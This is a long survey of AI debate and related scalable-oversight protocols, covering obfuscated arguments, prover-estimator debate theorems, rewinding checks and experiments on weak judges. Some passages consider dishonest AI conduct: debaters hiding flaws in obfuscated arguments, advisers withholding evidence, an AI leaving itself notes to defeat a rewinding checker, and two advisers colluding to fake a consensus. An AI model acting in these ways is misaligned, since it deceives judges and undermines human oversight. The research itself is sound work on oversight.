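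They consider the restriction natural when the steps depend on people's judgement. For example, a case for a new drug is weak if it would collapse because one reviewer misread one study. Alice also needs only one robust argument for her answer, even if she knows many fragile ones. This is less reassuring if her only argument is a long proof.

### Testing whether Alice can solve such problems at all

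When Alice says that RSA-2048 has no factor in some range, she is claiming to know something she couldn't have found out. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explores a way for Bob to expose this. He multiplies two large primes and gives the product to a fresh copy of Alice that hasn't seen the debate. He then asks the copy which ranges contain the factors, and he can check its answer because he chose the primes. If the copy can't answer, the judge has reason to doubt that Alice knew the answer for RSA-2048.

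Bob wouldn't have to find the flaw, and Alice wouldn't have to write out the whole argument. But Bob has to be able to invent a problem whose answer he knows and that Alice can't tell from the real one. If she can tell them apart, her copy may admit ignorance on Bob's problem while she still claims knowledge on the real one. She could then say that Bob's problem was harder.

Bob can't plant an answer in some hard problems, and these can look much like problems where he can. Suppose the problem is to find an input whose hash, the kind of fingerprint that rollups use, is all zeros. Bob can't prepare an example, because finding even one such input is hard for him too. If the target can be any hash, he can choose an input, compute its hash and ask Alice to find an input that produces it.

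The researchers didn't know which classes of problems would allow such tests, or how to define "related" so that failure on one problem is reliable evidence about another. The later prover-estimator debate doesn't require Bob to find the flaw. Instead, Alice has to find a mistake in the probabilities he assigns to her subclaims.

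## Debating with probabilities instead of objections

Bob loses to an obfuscated argument because the rules require him to say where the flaw is. Researchers have tried to get around this by having Alice write out enough of her argument that a debater of limited power can find the flaw by reading it. They have also tried letting Bob answer with probabilities, which Alice then has to show are wrong.

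### Writing out every step

In doubly-efficient debate, the 2023 protocol with the caffeine studies, Brown-Cohen and colleagues had Alice write out every step. The protocol is called doubly efficient because it saves work for both the debaters and the judge.

An honest debater needs little more computing power than it takes to solve the problem. If the solution takes T steps, the debater's work is proportional to T log T. A dishonest opponent can have unlimited power and still lose, because any error it makes is somewhere in a record that the honest debater can read from beginning to end.

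The judge needs only a fixed number of human opinions if every question put to people has a definite answer. If people disagree, the number needed depends on how much the task magnifies small errors. Brown-Cohen and colleagues measure this magnification with a number K. If each predicted opinion is off by at most one percentage point, the probability of the final answer shifts by at most K points. The number of opinions needed grows with K², so the 20 million needed when K is 1 become 2 billion when K is 10. In a long chain of judgements, K can be as large as the number of steps, and then the protocol saves no human effort. The theorem also guarantees a correct verdict only 60 per cent of the time. To be 95 per cent sure, one would have to hold about 65 debates and take the majority verdict.

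Alice also has to write out even the steps that Bob would never dispute, so the protocol gives up the saving from recursion.

### How a debate in probabilities works

Prover-estimator debate, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues first published in 2025, goes back to explaining only one part of the argument. Alice is the prover and Bob the estimator:

1. Alice answers the question yes or no. Bob gives the probability that the answer is yes.
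2. Alice says whether Bob's probability is too high, too low or about right. She then splits the question into subclaims, with a rule for combining them, such as "all must be true" or "most must be true".
3. Bob gives a probability for each subclaim in turn. After each one, a random draw with that probability marks the subclaim true or false, and Bob can take the earlier marks into account.
4. The combining rule turns the marks into a provisional yes or no. Alice gains if this differs from Bob's earlier probability in the direction she named, and loses if it differs in the other direction.
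5. Alice picks one subclaim, and steps 2 to 4 repeat for it.
6. When a claim is small enough, a person judges it, and Alice gains or loses in the same way.

If Bob says 40 per cent and Alice says that is too low, she gains 0.6 for a yes and loses 0.4 for a no, with both amounts multiplied by a weight that grows each round. Bob's score is always the opposite of hers. Alice also gets a small reward at the start if a random draw using Bob's first probability matches her answer. At the end, a copy of Alice that hasn't seen the debate supplies the last piece of the argument, so she can't tailor it to where the debate ended.

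Suppose a change to a program works only if both of its halves work, and both do. Alice splits the question once, and then a person checks one half. The opening payment is 1/4, the first round has a weight of 1/2, and the human check has a weight of 1. If Alice is honest and always picks the half that Bob has most wrong, her average payoffs are:

| Bob's probabilities | Opening | First round | Human check | Total |
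|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% throughout | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 40% overall, then 100% for each half | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0 | 0.40 |
| 40% overall, then 70% for each half, never both broken | 0.10 | 0 | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| 40% overall, then 40% for one half and 100% for the other | 0.10 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.70 |

Bob loses least by telling the truth. If he starts with a false figure, he must either abandon it during the debate or keep it until a person contradicts him. Either way, he loses more than he saved on the opening payment.

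### One flaw among ten subclaims

Now suppose Alice is dishonest. She supports a false claim with ten subclaims, all of which must be true for the claim to hold. Exactly one is false, but neither she nor Bob can tell which, as in the RSA-2048 debate. Under the old rules, Bob had to pick one subclaim to object to and was usually wrong.

Here he can express what he knows. He gives the claim a probability of zero, so Alice gets no opening payment. He then gives the first subclaim 90 per cent. If the draw marks it true, he gives the second 8/9, and so on. Once the draw marks a subclaim false, he gives the rest 100 per cent. The draw always marks exactly one subclaim false, which is consistent with the zero he gave the claim, so Alice gains nothing in this round either.

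Each subclaim has a 10 per cent chance of being false, and Alice has to continue with one of them. If she says the 90 per cent probability that it is true is too low, she gains 0.1 when it is true and loses 0.9 when it is false. Her average gain is 0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9, which is zero. With q subclaims, she usually gains 1/q but loses 1 − 1/q once in q times on average, so her average gain is still zero. The same is true if she says "too high".

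If Alice knew where the flaw was, she could gain an advantage by always picking a true subclaim. But the protocol assumes that Bob can consult Alice's strategy, so he can use whatever she knows to improve his probabilities. Brown-Cohen and colleagues compare this to code review, where a reviewer often can't find a bug but can tell where one is likely and ask for tests there.

### When small errors add up

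Bob can use the same method against a sound argument. Suppose Alice's claim rests on 1,000 subclaims that must all be true, and all of them are. Bob says that one is false but he doesn't know which, and gives each a probability of 99.9 per cent. According to him, the claim is certainly false, but his probability for any single subclaim is off by only 0.1 percentage points. Alice knows that every subclaim is true, but she can win only 0.001 by proving any one of them.

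How far Bob can shift the conclusion through small errors on the subclaims depends on the argument's stability, usually written ρ. An argument has stability ρ if, whenever Bob's overall probability for each subclaim is off by at most ε, his implied probability for the conclusion is off by at most ρε, even if his errors tend to coincide. A higher ρ means a more delicate argument, and here ρ is 1,000.

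In an example from Brown-Cohen and colleagues, the evidence for a drug consists of many trials, and a two-thirds majority has a stability of 4. If 8 of 12 trials really show a benefit, and the drug passes when more than half do, Bob needs at least two of the eight to come out negative in a random draw to make the drug fail. If his probability for each is off by 5 percentage points, 0.4 of them come out negative per draw on average, so two or more can come out negative in at most 20 per cent of draws, four times his 5-point error. If only 7 of the 12 trials showed a benefit, one negative result would be enough, and the stability would be 7.

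For votes like this, ρ equals the sensitivity measure of Li and colleagues. Scientists make a similar check when they drop each study from a meta-analysis in turn to see whether the conclusion still holds.

Stability also determines how much weight each round gets, which is ρ times the weight of the round before. Bob can shrink his largest error by at most a factor of ρ if he spreads it over subclaims, so the growing weights cancel his gain.

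### What the corrected theorem guarantees

The version of July 2026 gives two guarantees for a debate with d levels of splitting:

- **Completeness.** Suppose an honest Alice can get the question and all its subclaims right on all but a share γ of questions, and the argument has stability ρ on all but a share γ. Then on at least 1 − 2γ of the questions, she can expect a reward of at least 1/ρ^(d+1), however powerful Bob is.
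- **Soundness.** For any Alice, there is a Bob who limits her average reward to c/ρ^(d+1) + η. Here c is the share of questions she answers correctly, and η is a margin that a larger Bob can make smaller.

With a stability of 4 and three levels, an honest Alice can expect a reward of at least 1/256 where the guarantee applies. An Alice who is right only 80 per cent of the time gets at most 0.8/256 plus the margin. Soundness doesn't require stability, so an honest Alice may lose her reward if her argument is unstable, but an unstable argument doesn't help a dishonest Alice on average.

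The theorem concerns averages over many questions. A person who watches one debate may still reward a wrong answer, so the protocol is better suited to training than to settling a particular question. If each condition for completeness fails on at most 1 per cent of questions and training gets close enough to best play, Alice is wrong on less than 5 per cent of questions. In best play, Alice commits to a strategy and Bob then finds his best response, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues recommend updating Bob several times for each update to Alice.

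The proof starts Bob at even odds and corrects his probabilities whenever Alice's strategy can distinguish his random draws from the true answers. The number of corrections has a limit, so a suitable Bob exists and isn't too large. But nobody could train Bob this way, because every correction requires the true answers.

The main theorem in the 2025 preprint contained an error, and the corrected version promises less:

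| | 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Where stability measures Bob's errors | each probability, given the earlier marks | each subclaim's overall probability |
| Largest error in the conclusion | half as large | ρ times as large |
| Honest Alice's guaranteed reward | about 1/n for a question of n bits | 1/ρ^(d+1) |
| How Bob's size grows with q subclaims per level | q × 2^(2q) | q × 2^(3q) |

A vote among three reviewers shows why the new way of measuring errors matters. Suppose a claim stands if at least two reviewers endorse it, and all three do. Bob gives each of them a 10 per cent chance of rejecting it. If these chances are independent, the claim fails 2.8 per cent of the time. But Bob can instead say that the reviewers reject in pairs, with a 5 per cent chance for each of the three pairs. Each reviewer still has a 10 per cent chance of rejecting, but the claim now fails 15 per cent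 of the time. This problem didn't arise under the 2025 definition, which also limited Bob's error about the second reviewer once the first had rejected. Under the new definition, errors in the conclusion can be at least as large as errors in the subclaims for any argument that the subclaims could overturn.

### A chain of 1,024 steps

Suppose Alice makes an argument in which every step must hold. She splits each claim into two subclaims and repeats this for ten levels, ending with 1,024 steps. If Bob is off by some amount on each of two subclaims and says they never fail together, he is off by twice that amount on the conclusion, so the stability is 2. An honest Alice's guaranteed reward is 1/2^11, or 1/2,048, while a single human check can change the payoff by almost 1.

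If Alice has hidden one false step that neither debater can find, the path she picks leads to it in only one of 1,024 debates. The trainers therefore need about a thousand debates, each with a human check, to get a useful signal from such arguments. The protocol saves no human work in this case, because a person could check all 1,024 steps of one argument with the same effort and know whether it was sound.

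Bob may need far more computing power than that comparison suggests. The theorem's upper limit on his size is proportional to q × 2^(3q) × n × d²/η², where n is the length of the question in bits. The margin η has to be well below 1/2,048, or it would hide the difference between an honest and a dishonest Alice. If η is a twentieth of 1/2,048, the factor 1/η² alone is about 1.7 billion. A real Bob might need much less than the upper limit, but the theorem gives no reason to expect that.

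Arguments with some redundancy do better. Suppose Alice splits each claim into three true subclaims, any two of which are enough to prove it. The stability is 1.5, as with the three reviewers, and after ten levels her guaranteed reward is about 1/86. A person who checked only two subclaims at each split would have to check 1,024 steps. The number of debates needed for a training signal grows roughly as ρ^d, the stability raised to the number of levels, which is about 58 here.

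### The price of using probabilities

More redundancy usually means more subclaims per level, which increases the computation Bob has to do. He needs a probability for every combination of true and false answers, and q subclaims have 2^q combinations. The factor q × 2^(3q) is 128 for two subclaims and 1,536 for three. For the 12 drug trials it is about 800 billion, and for 99 papers it has 92 digits. The theorem is therefore useful only when each level has few subclaims, but the most robust arguments tend to draw on many.

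As in Li and colleagues' protocol, a sound argument can also fail if it is too delicate. If its ρ is above the limit set in advance, Bob can profit from assigning it low probabilities.

In 2025, Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggested supporting each delicate step with several independent pieces of evidence and taking a majority vote. Five studies that share a faulty measuring instrument would pass such a vote. The protocol doesn't check that the evidence is independent, so the judge would have to establish that some other way. Using the vote therefore makes safety depend on independence, which the protocol otherwise doesn't need to assume.

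Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025) announced the protocol in *Prover-Estimator Debate*. Beth Barnes, whose physics debates had revealed the problem of obfuscated arguments, praised the technical work but didn't think it should much change anyone's view of whether such arguments threaten methods that split questions into parts. The later correction supports her caution, since the protocol's savings now depend even more on what kind of argument Alice has.

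The protocol has had little practical testing. One experiment tried to train language models with it on difficult multiple-choice questions about long texts, where the experimenters knew the answers, but the training failed. The experimenters concluded that larger models alone wouldn't fix this, because the training didn't meet the theory's assumptions about how the two sides adapt to each other. This was one attempt on one kind of task, but it shows that debaters may not learn to play well even when the theorem is favourable.

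### Rewinding a single prover

Another line of work does without the second debater. In *How to Avoid Debate*, Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) object that debate needs two AI systems with equal abilities and the right incentives, one of which is truthful. Debate's proponents hope that training will produce the truthful one, but Chen and colleagues consider this too uncertain to rely on.

A single prover can't always convince a checker efficiently. If the result of a task depends on every human opinion being right, the checker has to verify them all. Chen and colleagues therefore give methods for two special cases. In one, any task is allowed, but the outside answers it relies on must follow a simple algebraic formula, a low-degree polynomial. In the other, the task must be robust, meaning its result stays the same if a small share of the opinions change. They argue that robustness is a natural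 requirement because people make mistakes, and a result that one mistake could overturn isn't worth much.

Guan, Kalai and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding*, published a more efficient method for robust tasks in October. It relies on the checker's ability to save an AI system's state and restore it later:

1. The AI carries out the whole task, predicts every human opinion it needs, and fixes an encoded record of all this. The encoding ensures that any two different records differ in many places.
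2. The checker saves the AI's state.
3. To read one place in the record, the checker restores that state and asks for it. The checker restores the state again before the next question, so no answer can depend on the other questions.
4. The checker uses a few such readings to test whether the record follows the rules of the task, and then compares a random sample of the predicted opinions with real ones.

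Suppose the result of the task stays the same even if up to 10 per cent of the opinions are wrong. If the AI's answer is wrong, either its record breaks the rules or more than 10 per cent of its predicted opinions are false. A sample of 18 opinions would miss all the false ones at most 15 per cent of the time, and further runs reduce that risk.

As in cross-examination, the AI can't adapt its answers to later questions, but no opponent has to find a flaw or decide what to ask. Only the human opinions have to be robust, because the encoding makes even a single false step in the mechanical part of the task detectable. In principle, the method could therefore handle a program with a trillion mechanical steps, although the AI would have to run all of them.

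The method has several other requirements:

- The AI must have no memory outside the state that the checker restores. An AI that could leave itself a note in a file or on the internet could coordinate its answers, and the guarantee would fail.
- The same question to a person must always get the same answer.
- In general, the checker must first process a full description of the task, though they can reuse the result for many inputs.
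- Saving and restoring the AI must be cheap. Guan and colleagues treat it as free, but with a large model each restoration means copying its state.

Their small experiment used images of handwritten digits, with a simple classifier standing in for the human judge. Given six randomly selected pixels from an image, the classifier named the right digit 59.4 per cent of the time. The task was to run it on many such selections and report whether more than half of its answers matched a proposed digit. The number of selections ranged from 256 to about 67 million.

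The checker needed about 76 answers from the classifier regardless of the task's size, and had less than a one-in-a-trillion chance of accepting a false result. On the largest tasks, the checker took about an eighth as long as direct computation, and the prover took about 60 times as long. The classifier's answers came from a table prepared in advance, so the checker would save far more time if each answer required a person or a large model.

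The researchers selected 50 images for which the vote was clear, so the experiment doesn't show how often real tasks are robust. The task also doesn't need a prover, because anyone can find out which way a large majority voted by asking the classifier about roughly 76 random selections and counting the answers. The protocol becomes useful when a task does something more complicated with the answers, or when later questions depend on earlier ones. Guan and colleagues did not test such a task.

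## Whether judges pick the right side

All of these protocols end with a judge who must decide something correctly, and the theorems assume that the judge does. Only experiments can show whether real judges do, and so far the results depend heavily on whether the judge lacks information or ability. Early experiments mostly created an information gap by hiding some of the evidence from the judge. More recent ones create an ability gap by showing the judge everything and using debaters who reason better than the judge.

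### A digit in six pixels

Irving and colleagues ran the first experiment in 2018 with MNIST, a collection of images of handwritten digits. The judge was a small image classifier that had learned to name a digit from a few random pixels. Two debaters, played by a search program, saw the whole image. One claimed the true digit and the other a false one. They took turns choosing pixels to show the judge but couldn't alter them.

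The classifier was right 59.4 per cent of the time when given six random pixels and 88.9 per cent when given six pixels from a debate. With four pixels, the figures were 48.2 and 85.2 per cent.

So pixels from a debate are much more useful than random ones. But a single adviser would also choose pixels carefully, and the experiment didn't include one. Researchers who later rebuilt the experiment added a single adviser. They used six sets of images, cut each image into 36 cells and showed the judge four of the cells. The adviser claimed whichever answer it could make the judge believe most strongly. With a judge trained on random cells, as in 2018, the first debater's answer was right 4.8 to 22.9 percentage points more often than the lone adviser's.

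They also found a method that did almost as well without debaters or advisers. It averaged the judge's opinion over all 58,905 ways to pick four of the 36 cells, and debate never beat it by more than 2.9 points.

Debate lost its advantage over the adviser when the researchers trained each judge on the cells that its own method produced. On handwritten digits, with a judge that could also see the claim, the adviser's answers were right 94 per cent of the time and those from two-turn debates 93 to 94 per cent. Apparently the opponent had helped mainly by keeping the adviser away from rare combinations of cells that fooled the judge. With enough practice, a judge can learn to distrust those combinations without an opponent. People rarely get that much practice, so they may be closer to a judge without this training.

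In *Debating for Better Reasoning* (2025), two AI models that can see an image argue about it before a judge model that reads only text. They debate only when they disagree, and each defends its own answer. The judge's verdicts were right more often than either model's answers. But because the judge can't check the image, an eloquent model that describes things that aren't there can lead it to a false conclusion. The researchers suggest that future judges could see part of the image.

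### Stories the judge hasn't read

In an early experiment with text, *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022), people who knew a long passage wrote one argument for the correct answer to a question about it and one for an incorrect answer. Other people, who hadn't read the whole passage, then chose between the two answers. The arguments didn't make them more accurate, but short extracts from the passage did, even without arguments.

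With only one argument per side, neither side can reply to the other, so the same group added a round of counterarguments in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*. The judges did about equally well with and without the arguments.

Michael and colleagues got a better result a year later with questions of the same kind. Their debaters included members of New York University's debate team. Debates could run for several rounds, and judges could ask questions. Judges picked the correct answer 84 per cent of the time, compared with 74 per cent in consultancy, where they heard from a single adviser. The debates were about a third shorter than the consultancies.

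The researchers then examined the judges' errors. In the debates, 46 per cent came from mistakes by the honest debater, such as leaving out important evidence. If the honest debaters had avoided these mistakes and won all of those debates, accuracy would have been about 91 per cent. In consultancy, 52 per cent of the errors occurred because the adviser withheld the relevant evidence from the judge. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) identifies the same cause in its review of these experiments. A more skilled adviser would presumably withhold evidence more often.

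This suggests that more skilled arguers help judges in debate and hurt them in consultancy. Results with GPT-4, which argued some of the cases in place of people, also support this. Judges were more accurate with humans than with GPT-4 in debate, but less accurate with humans in consultancy. GPT-4 was a weaker debater than the humans in 2023, so debate looked likely to work better as models improved.

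In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) had AI models debate each other before human or AI judges. The human judges were right 88 per cent of the time after a debate, compared with 60 per cent when they answered without help. AI judges were right 76 per cent of the time when the debaters had been optimised to persuade. Quanta Magazine reports that AI judges scored 54 per cent without a debate, barely better than chance.

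Khan and colleagues also found that human judges' confidence ratings matched their actual accuracy more closely in debate than in consultancy. When the researchers discarded the least confident verdicts, judges remained more accurate in debate at every cut-off they used. In practice, a supervisor could accept the confident verdicts and send the rest for closer study.

### What a verified quotation adds

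In these experiments, debaters could quote the story, which the judge could not see. If a program checks each quotation against the text and marks the ones that match, the judge can be sure those words are in the story. A marked quotation serves the same purpose as a revealed pixel. Without it, the judge has only the debaters' word for what the story contains.

Suppose the question is whether a ship's captain regrets leaving home. Alice, defending the wrong answer, quotes the captain as saying "I would do it again." The words are in the story, so the program marks them as verified. Bob quotes the next sentence, in which the captain's hands shake and the first officer looks away. The program can detect only invented quotations, so the judge relies on Bob to point out misleading ones.

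Quotations also make it harder to tell what the debate itself contributed. Extracts alone had helped Parrish's judges, but arguments had not. Elasky and colleagues note that debate's advantage in these experiments weakens when the judge can see the passage, which suggests that part of the gain came from finding the relevant lines. This is useful, particularly when there is a lot of evidence, but a search tool might do it as well. Finding the lines also wouldn't help a judge who has all of the evidence but can't follow the reasoning.

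In mathematics or programming, debaters often have nothing to quote. They and the judge see the same problem, and software can't verify an inference by checking whether it appears in the text.

### When nothing is hidden

Kenton and colleagues tested both gaps in 2024. In some tasks, they hid a text from the judge, as before. In others, which covered mathematics, coding, logic and questions about images, the judge saw everything. The judges were AI models weaker than the debaters.

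Debate beat consultancy on every task when a coin flip decided which answer the adviser had to defend. It also beat having the judge answer alone when the judge couldn't see the text, but on the other tasks it only sometimes helped. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* states more bluntly that without hidden information, debate doesn't do significantly better than asking the weak judge directly.

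A judge who can already solve a problem may do worse after reading a good case for the wrong answer, and one who can't solve it may be unable to tell which case is better. Debate has to help with problems between these extremes, and that range may be narrow. Some researchers spent a few weeks testing GPT-4 as both judge and debater with nothing hidden, before they turned to stories hidden from the judge. The transcripts mostly added noise where GPT-4 already did well alone, and its arguments were too weak to help where it did badly.

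Kenton and colleagues found a clearer benefit in open debates, where one debater defends the answer it prefers. With a single adviser who chose freely, judges were about equally convinced whether the choice was right or wrong. In open debate, they followed the debater's choice less often. Their accuracy fell a little when the debater had chosen correctly and rose a lot when it had chosen incorrectly. If this result holds up, the gain is worth the loss for training, because a judge who approves whatever the adviser prefers will reinforce the adviser's existing mistakes.

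They also found that stronger debaters made judges more accurate, though the effect was smaller than in the experiments with hidden stories. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, studied this relationship across many models, using questions about common misconceptions. More capable debaters were no better at fooling a given judge, presumably because their opponents had improved equally. Judges picked the right side more often when they were more capable themselves, which is good news if the judge can keep improving. This helps less when the judge is a person, whose general ability stays about the same while the debaters' ability grows.

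### A critic who is better at spotting errors

Elasky and colleagues published the most detailed evidence on the ability gap, covering code and logic, in May 2026. A proposer model solves a problem, a critic agrees or disagrees with the solution, and both then defend their positions. A weaker judge sees the problem and the solution throughout and decides whether the solution is correct. They compare this with open consultancy, in which the proposer defends its solution without a critic.

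The tasks were 976 programming problems and 120 logic puzzles from a test called ARC-AGI-2, in which one has to work out the rule that changes one coloured grid into another. The gap in ability could be large. Gemini 3.1 Pro, one of the debaters, solved 62.5 per cent of the puzzles by itself, and its judge, Gemini 3 Flash, solved 12.5 per cent. In June, the researchers added between 700 and 750 mathematics problems per pair of models in *When does debate help a weak judge?*

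Because plain accuracy flatters a judge who approves everything, the researchers used macro-F1, which averages a score for recognising correct solutions with a score for recognising incorrect ones. If the proposer is right 60.8 per cent of the time, a judge who always agrees gets 0.38, and a perfect judge gets 1. These are the results from Elasky and colleagues:

| Task | Debater / judge | Solution alone | Proposer defends it | One critique | Full debate |
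|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro / 3 Flash | 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| Logic | Opus 4.6 / 4.5 | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.76 | 0.77 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B / 35B | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.85 | 0.83 |
| Mathematics | Qwen3.5-122B / 35B | 0.64 | 0.54 | 0.71 | 0.69 |
| Mathematics | gpt-oss-120B / 20B | 0.75 | 0.68 | 0.73 | 0.75 |
| Mathematics | Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 0.63 | 0.54 | 0.63 | 0.58 |
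| Code | gpt-oss-120B / 20B | 0.79 | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.79 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.75 | 0.74 |

Debate did significantly better than consultancy in the first five rows. In the first four, it also beat reading the solution alone, by between 5 and 19 points. In the fifth, the judge scored 0.75 after reading the solution alone, 0.68 when the proposer defended it, and 0.75 when a critic was also present, so debate only made up for the harm that the proposer's speeches had done.

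On code and logic, most of the gain came from rejecting wrong solutions. In the three successful pairings, judges approved wrong solutions 7 to 10 percentage points less often and rejected correct ones about as often as before. Approving wrong solutions is the more important error to reduce if the verdicts will be used to train a model, because rewarding a flawed solution teaches the model to repeat the flaw. A critic can point to an input that breaks a program, or to a square in a grid that doesn't fit the supposed rule, and the judge can check either.

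Elasky and colleagues then asked why debate had failed in the other two pairings on code. In the successful pairings, the critic was better than the judge at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones. In the two failures, critic and judge were about equally good at this, so the critic had nothing to add. Every debater in the study was better at checking solutions than at finding them, so that ability alone doesn't explain why some pairings failed.

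The judge also has to check what the critic says. The researchers read transcripts to see whether the judge had worked anything out for itself before reaching a correct verdict. In the successful pairings it nearly always had. The smaller gpt-oss judge did so in 67 to 82 per cent of cases without a critic but in only 16 to 31 per cent with one, when it mostly summarised what each side had said. The researchers call their explanation a hypothesis. The two conditions failed together in both unsuccessful pairings, so the five pairings can't show which matters more.

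Even the successful judges may not have done much checking. After they saw the critic's opinion, their scores came within three points of the critic's own. In the code experiment, the larger Qwen judge's recall, roughly the share of solutions it labelled correctly, was 0.88 when the critic was right and 0.47 when the critic was wrong. Some of that drop is expected because critics tend to be wrong on harder problems, but Elasky and colleagues say the judge was probably rubber-stamping the critic's opinion.

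If so, accepting the critic's opinion without a judge would give nearly the same result, because the critic here is competent and has no reason to lie. Researchers need a judge when the critic does have a reason to lie. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues argue in *Confirmation Bias* that researchers should check whether an oversight method beats simply deferring to the model it oversees.

Julian Michael, who led the 2023 experiment with human debaters, made a similar objection in a comment on the results. Michael thought that a critic who is free to agree makes the process more like an elaborate grading procedure than a debate, and that the adversarial case is the one that matters for supervising systems people can't trust. Michael also worried that macro-F1 favours judges who say yes and no about equally often. The researchers replied with figures for balanced accuracy, which averages a judge's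 accuracy on correct solutions and its accuracy on incorrect ones, so a random judge scores 50 per cent however often it says yes. On this measure, the first five pairings still improved by 6 to 14 points. The researchers also plan to test the adversarial version.

### How many turns a debate needs

The table also shows that one critique helped about as much as a whole debate. In the successful pairings on code and logic, judges gave the same verdict with and without the later speeches in 94 to 99 per cent of cases. On the programming problems, a second adviser working alone still did less well than debate, so the benefit seems to come from an independent check of the solution rather than from extra text.

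This agrees poorly with the hidden-story experiments, where debates of one or two turns failed and longer ones succeeded. The reason may be that a debater who knows a story needs several turns to bring out the relevant passages, while a critic who has found the input that crashes a program can state it in one.

Later turns may also matter more once debaters have been trained to win, because an untrained critic that mostly says what it believes leaves the writer little to correct. In their 2026 experiments with mathematics problems, Kenton and colleagues deliberately weakened the judge and found that the critic could easily sway it. Letting the writer answer the critic raised the weakened judge's accuracy almost to the level the ordinary judge had reached without that answer.

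Nearly all of these experiments use free-form debate, in which the debaters can say whatever they like within a length limit. Tan, Tsyplenkov and colleagues (2026) study this format in *Investigating the limits of free-form debate as a scalable oversight strategy*. The theorems are about debates that narrow to a single step, so results from free-form debate can't refute them and can't support them much.

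### Looking for the crux together

Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, removed the contest altogether. In their method, which they presented in July, two AI advisers start with different answers and share the goal of finding the correct one:

1. Each adviser reads the other's argument and names the crux, the premise or step on which their disagreement turns.
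2. Each reconsiders its answer in the light of that crux, and either keeps it or adopts the other's.
3. They stop when they agree, or after five turns.
4. The judge reads the exchange and gives an answer.

The researchers tested it on 620 very hard multiple-choice questions, mostly at graduate level. They kept only questions on which exactly one of the two advisers had started with the correct answer. In the debates used for comparison, each adviser had to defend its first answer to the end. Averaged over two pairs of advisers and two weak judges, the results were:

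| Method | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 19.6% |
| Debate | 49.2% |
| Two advisers who don't see each other's case | 57.0% |
| Looking for the crux together | 62.1% |
| The better adviser's first answer, with no judge | 64.6% |

One of the two answers was always correct, so a judge could have scored 50 per cent by guessing at random. The judges did no better than that with debates, and worse than they did with two separate cases. The advisers' replies to each other seem to have confused these judges more than they helped.

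The collaborative method scores well above debate but slightly below a policy of always believing the better adviser. It also leaves the judge with almost nothing to do, because the advisers agreed on about 98 per cent of the questions, and one judge, GPT-4o-mini, accepted the agreed answer 605 times out of 607. The method's score of 62.1 per cent therefore mostly measures how often the adviser who was right persuaded the one who was wrong.

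How often debates ended with the right answer varied a great deal. GLM-4.6 and Kimi K2 Thinking finished with the correct answer on 74 to 77 per cent of one set of science questions, up from 65 per cent for the better of the two at the start. On the hardest set, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 finished with the correct answer on 38 per cent, although Claude had started with it on 64 per cent. In many of those cases, Claude gave up a correct answer and the judge then approved the wrong one.

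Debate did better when the judge was stronger. The collaborative method was ahead by 6.3 points on average for the weakest judges, but debate was ahead by 3.7 and 2.8 points for two stronger groups. Jiang and colleagues suggest that stronger judges can extract useful information from the conflict itself. This fits Irving and Askell's older conjecture that debate helps only once the judge is good enough to follow it.

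What this implies about assigning advisers opposed sides depends on how far one trusts them. Jiang and colleagues assume that advisers generally follow instructions and reason reliably. If so, making one of them defend an answer it no longer believes wastes what it has learned. A doctor who sees that a colleague's diagnosis is better should say so, but debate with fixed positions forbids this. In the experiments of Elasky and colleagues, the critic may agree with the proposer, which avoids this waste while still providing an independent check.

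But people proposed debate for systems that might not be honest. Two advisers who both wanted the judge to accept a false answer could stage a disagreement, let one side concede, and present the answer as a consensus. A judge who accepts 605 out of 607 agreed answers would accept that one too. Debate is meant to prevent this by giving the advisers opposed rewards. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that a dishonest model would be a problem for their method and say the same of debate, but their experiment didn't include such a model. To measure how much opposed rewards help, researchers could instruct one adviser to mislead the judge under both methods and compare how often it succeeds.

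### Questions without an answer key

Questions with known answers tend to be easy to settle once somebody finds the right place to look. A wrong program fails on some input, and a false claim about a story conflicts with some sentence in it. A long report on public policy written by an AI system, an example Michael gives in the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*, is harder to judge. A bad report may contain no sentence that anyone can show to be false. It may leave out an option or give too much weight to one study, and the judge would have to decide how much that matters.

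Experimenters use the answers to score debates, and also to choose the judge's instructions by seeing which ones lead to correct verdicts. When Elasky and colleagues switched to simpler instructions, the advantage of debate over consultancy on code fell from 14 points to 7 for the larger Qwen pair. They also recommend checking, before relying on debate, that the critic is better than the judge at spotting errors. Experimenters can't run that check on questions that nobody can answer, so they would have to run it on easier questions and hope that the result carries over.

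Judges' accuracy on one set of questions doesn't always predict their accuracy on another, even when both sets have known answers. Jiang and colleagues ran debates in which judges were right 57 per cent of the time on average on one set of graduate-level science questions. On the hardest set, with the same advisers and judges, they were right 38 per cent of the time, well below the 50 per cent expected from guessing between the two answers.

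The judge's disadvantage may also be the wrong kind. Hiding a story from a capable reader doesn't impair the reader's judgement, but a person supervising a much more intelligent system may lack the concepts needed to follow the argument at all. Experiments usually substitute small AI models for such a person. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* warns that these models may reason so poorly about arguments that their verdicts are mostly noise, in which case a failed debate shows little about people. Real supervisors will probably have both less information and less ability than the debaters. Few experiments combine the two disadvantages, but *limited verification can hurt debate oversight* does. Its experiment used a judge smaller than the debaters and gave the judge only an adjustable portion of the fictional descriptions.

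Michael and colleagues note that their judges began with no strong opinion because they hadn't read the story being debated. They expect that debate might work differently on political or ethical questions, or on questions that draw on large bodies of scientific knowledge. In other experiments, judges may already know the answer, so Carro and colleagues asked judges for their answers before the debate as well as after.

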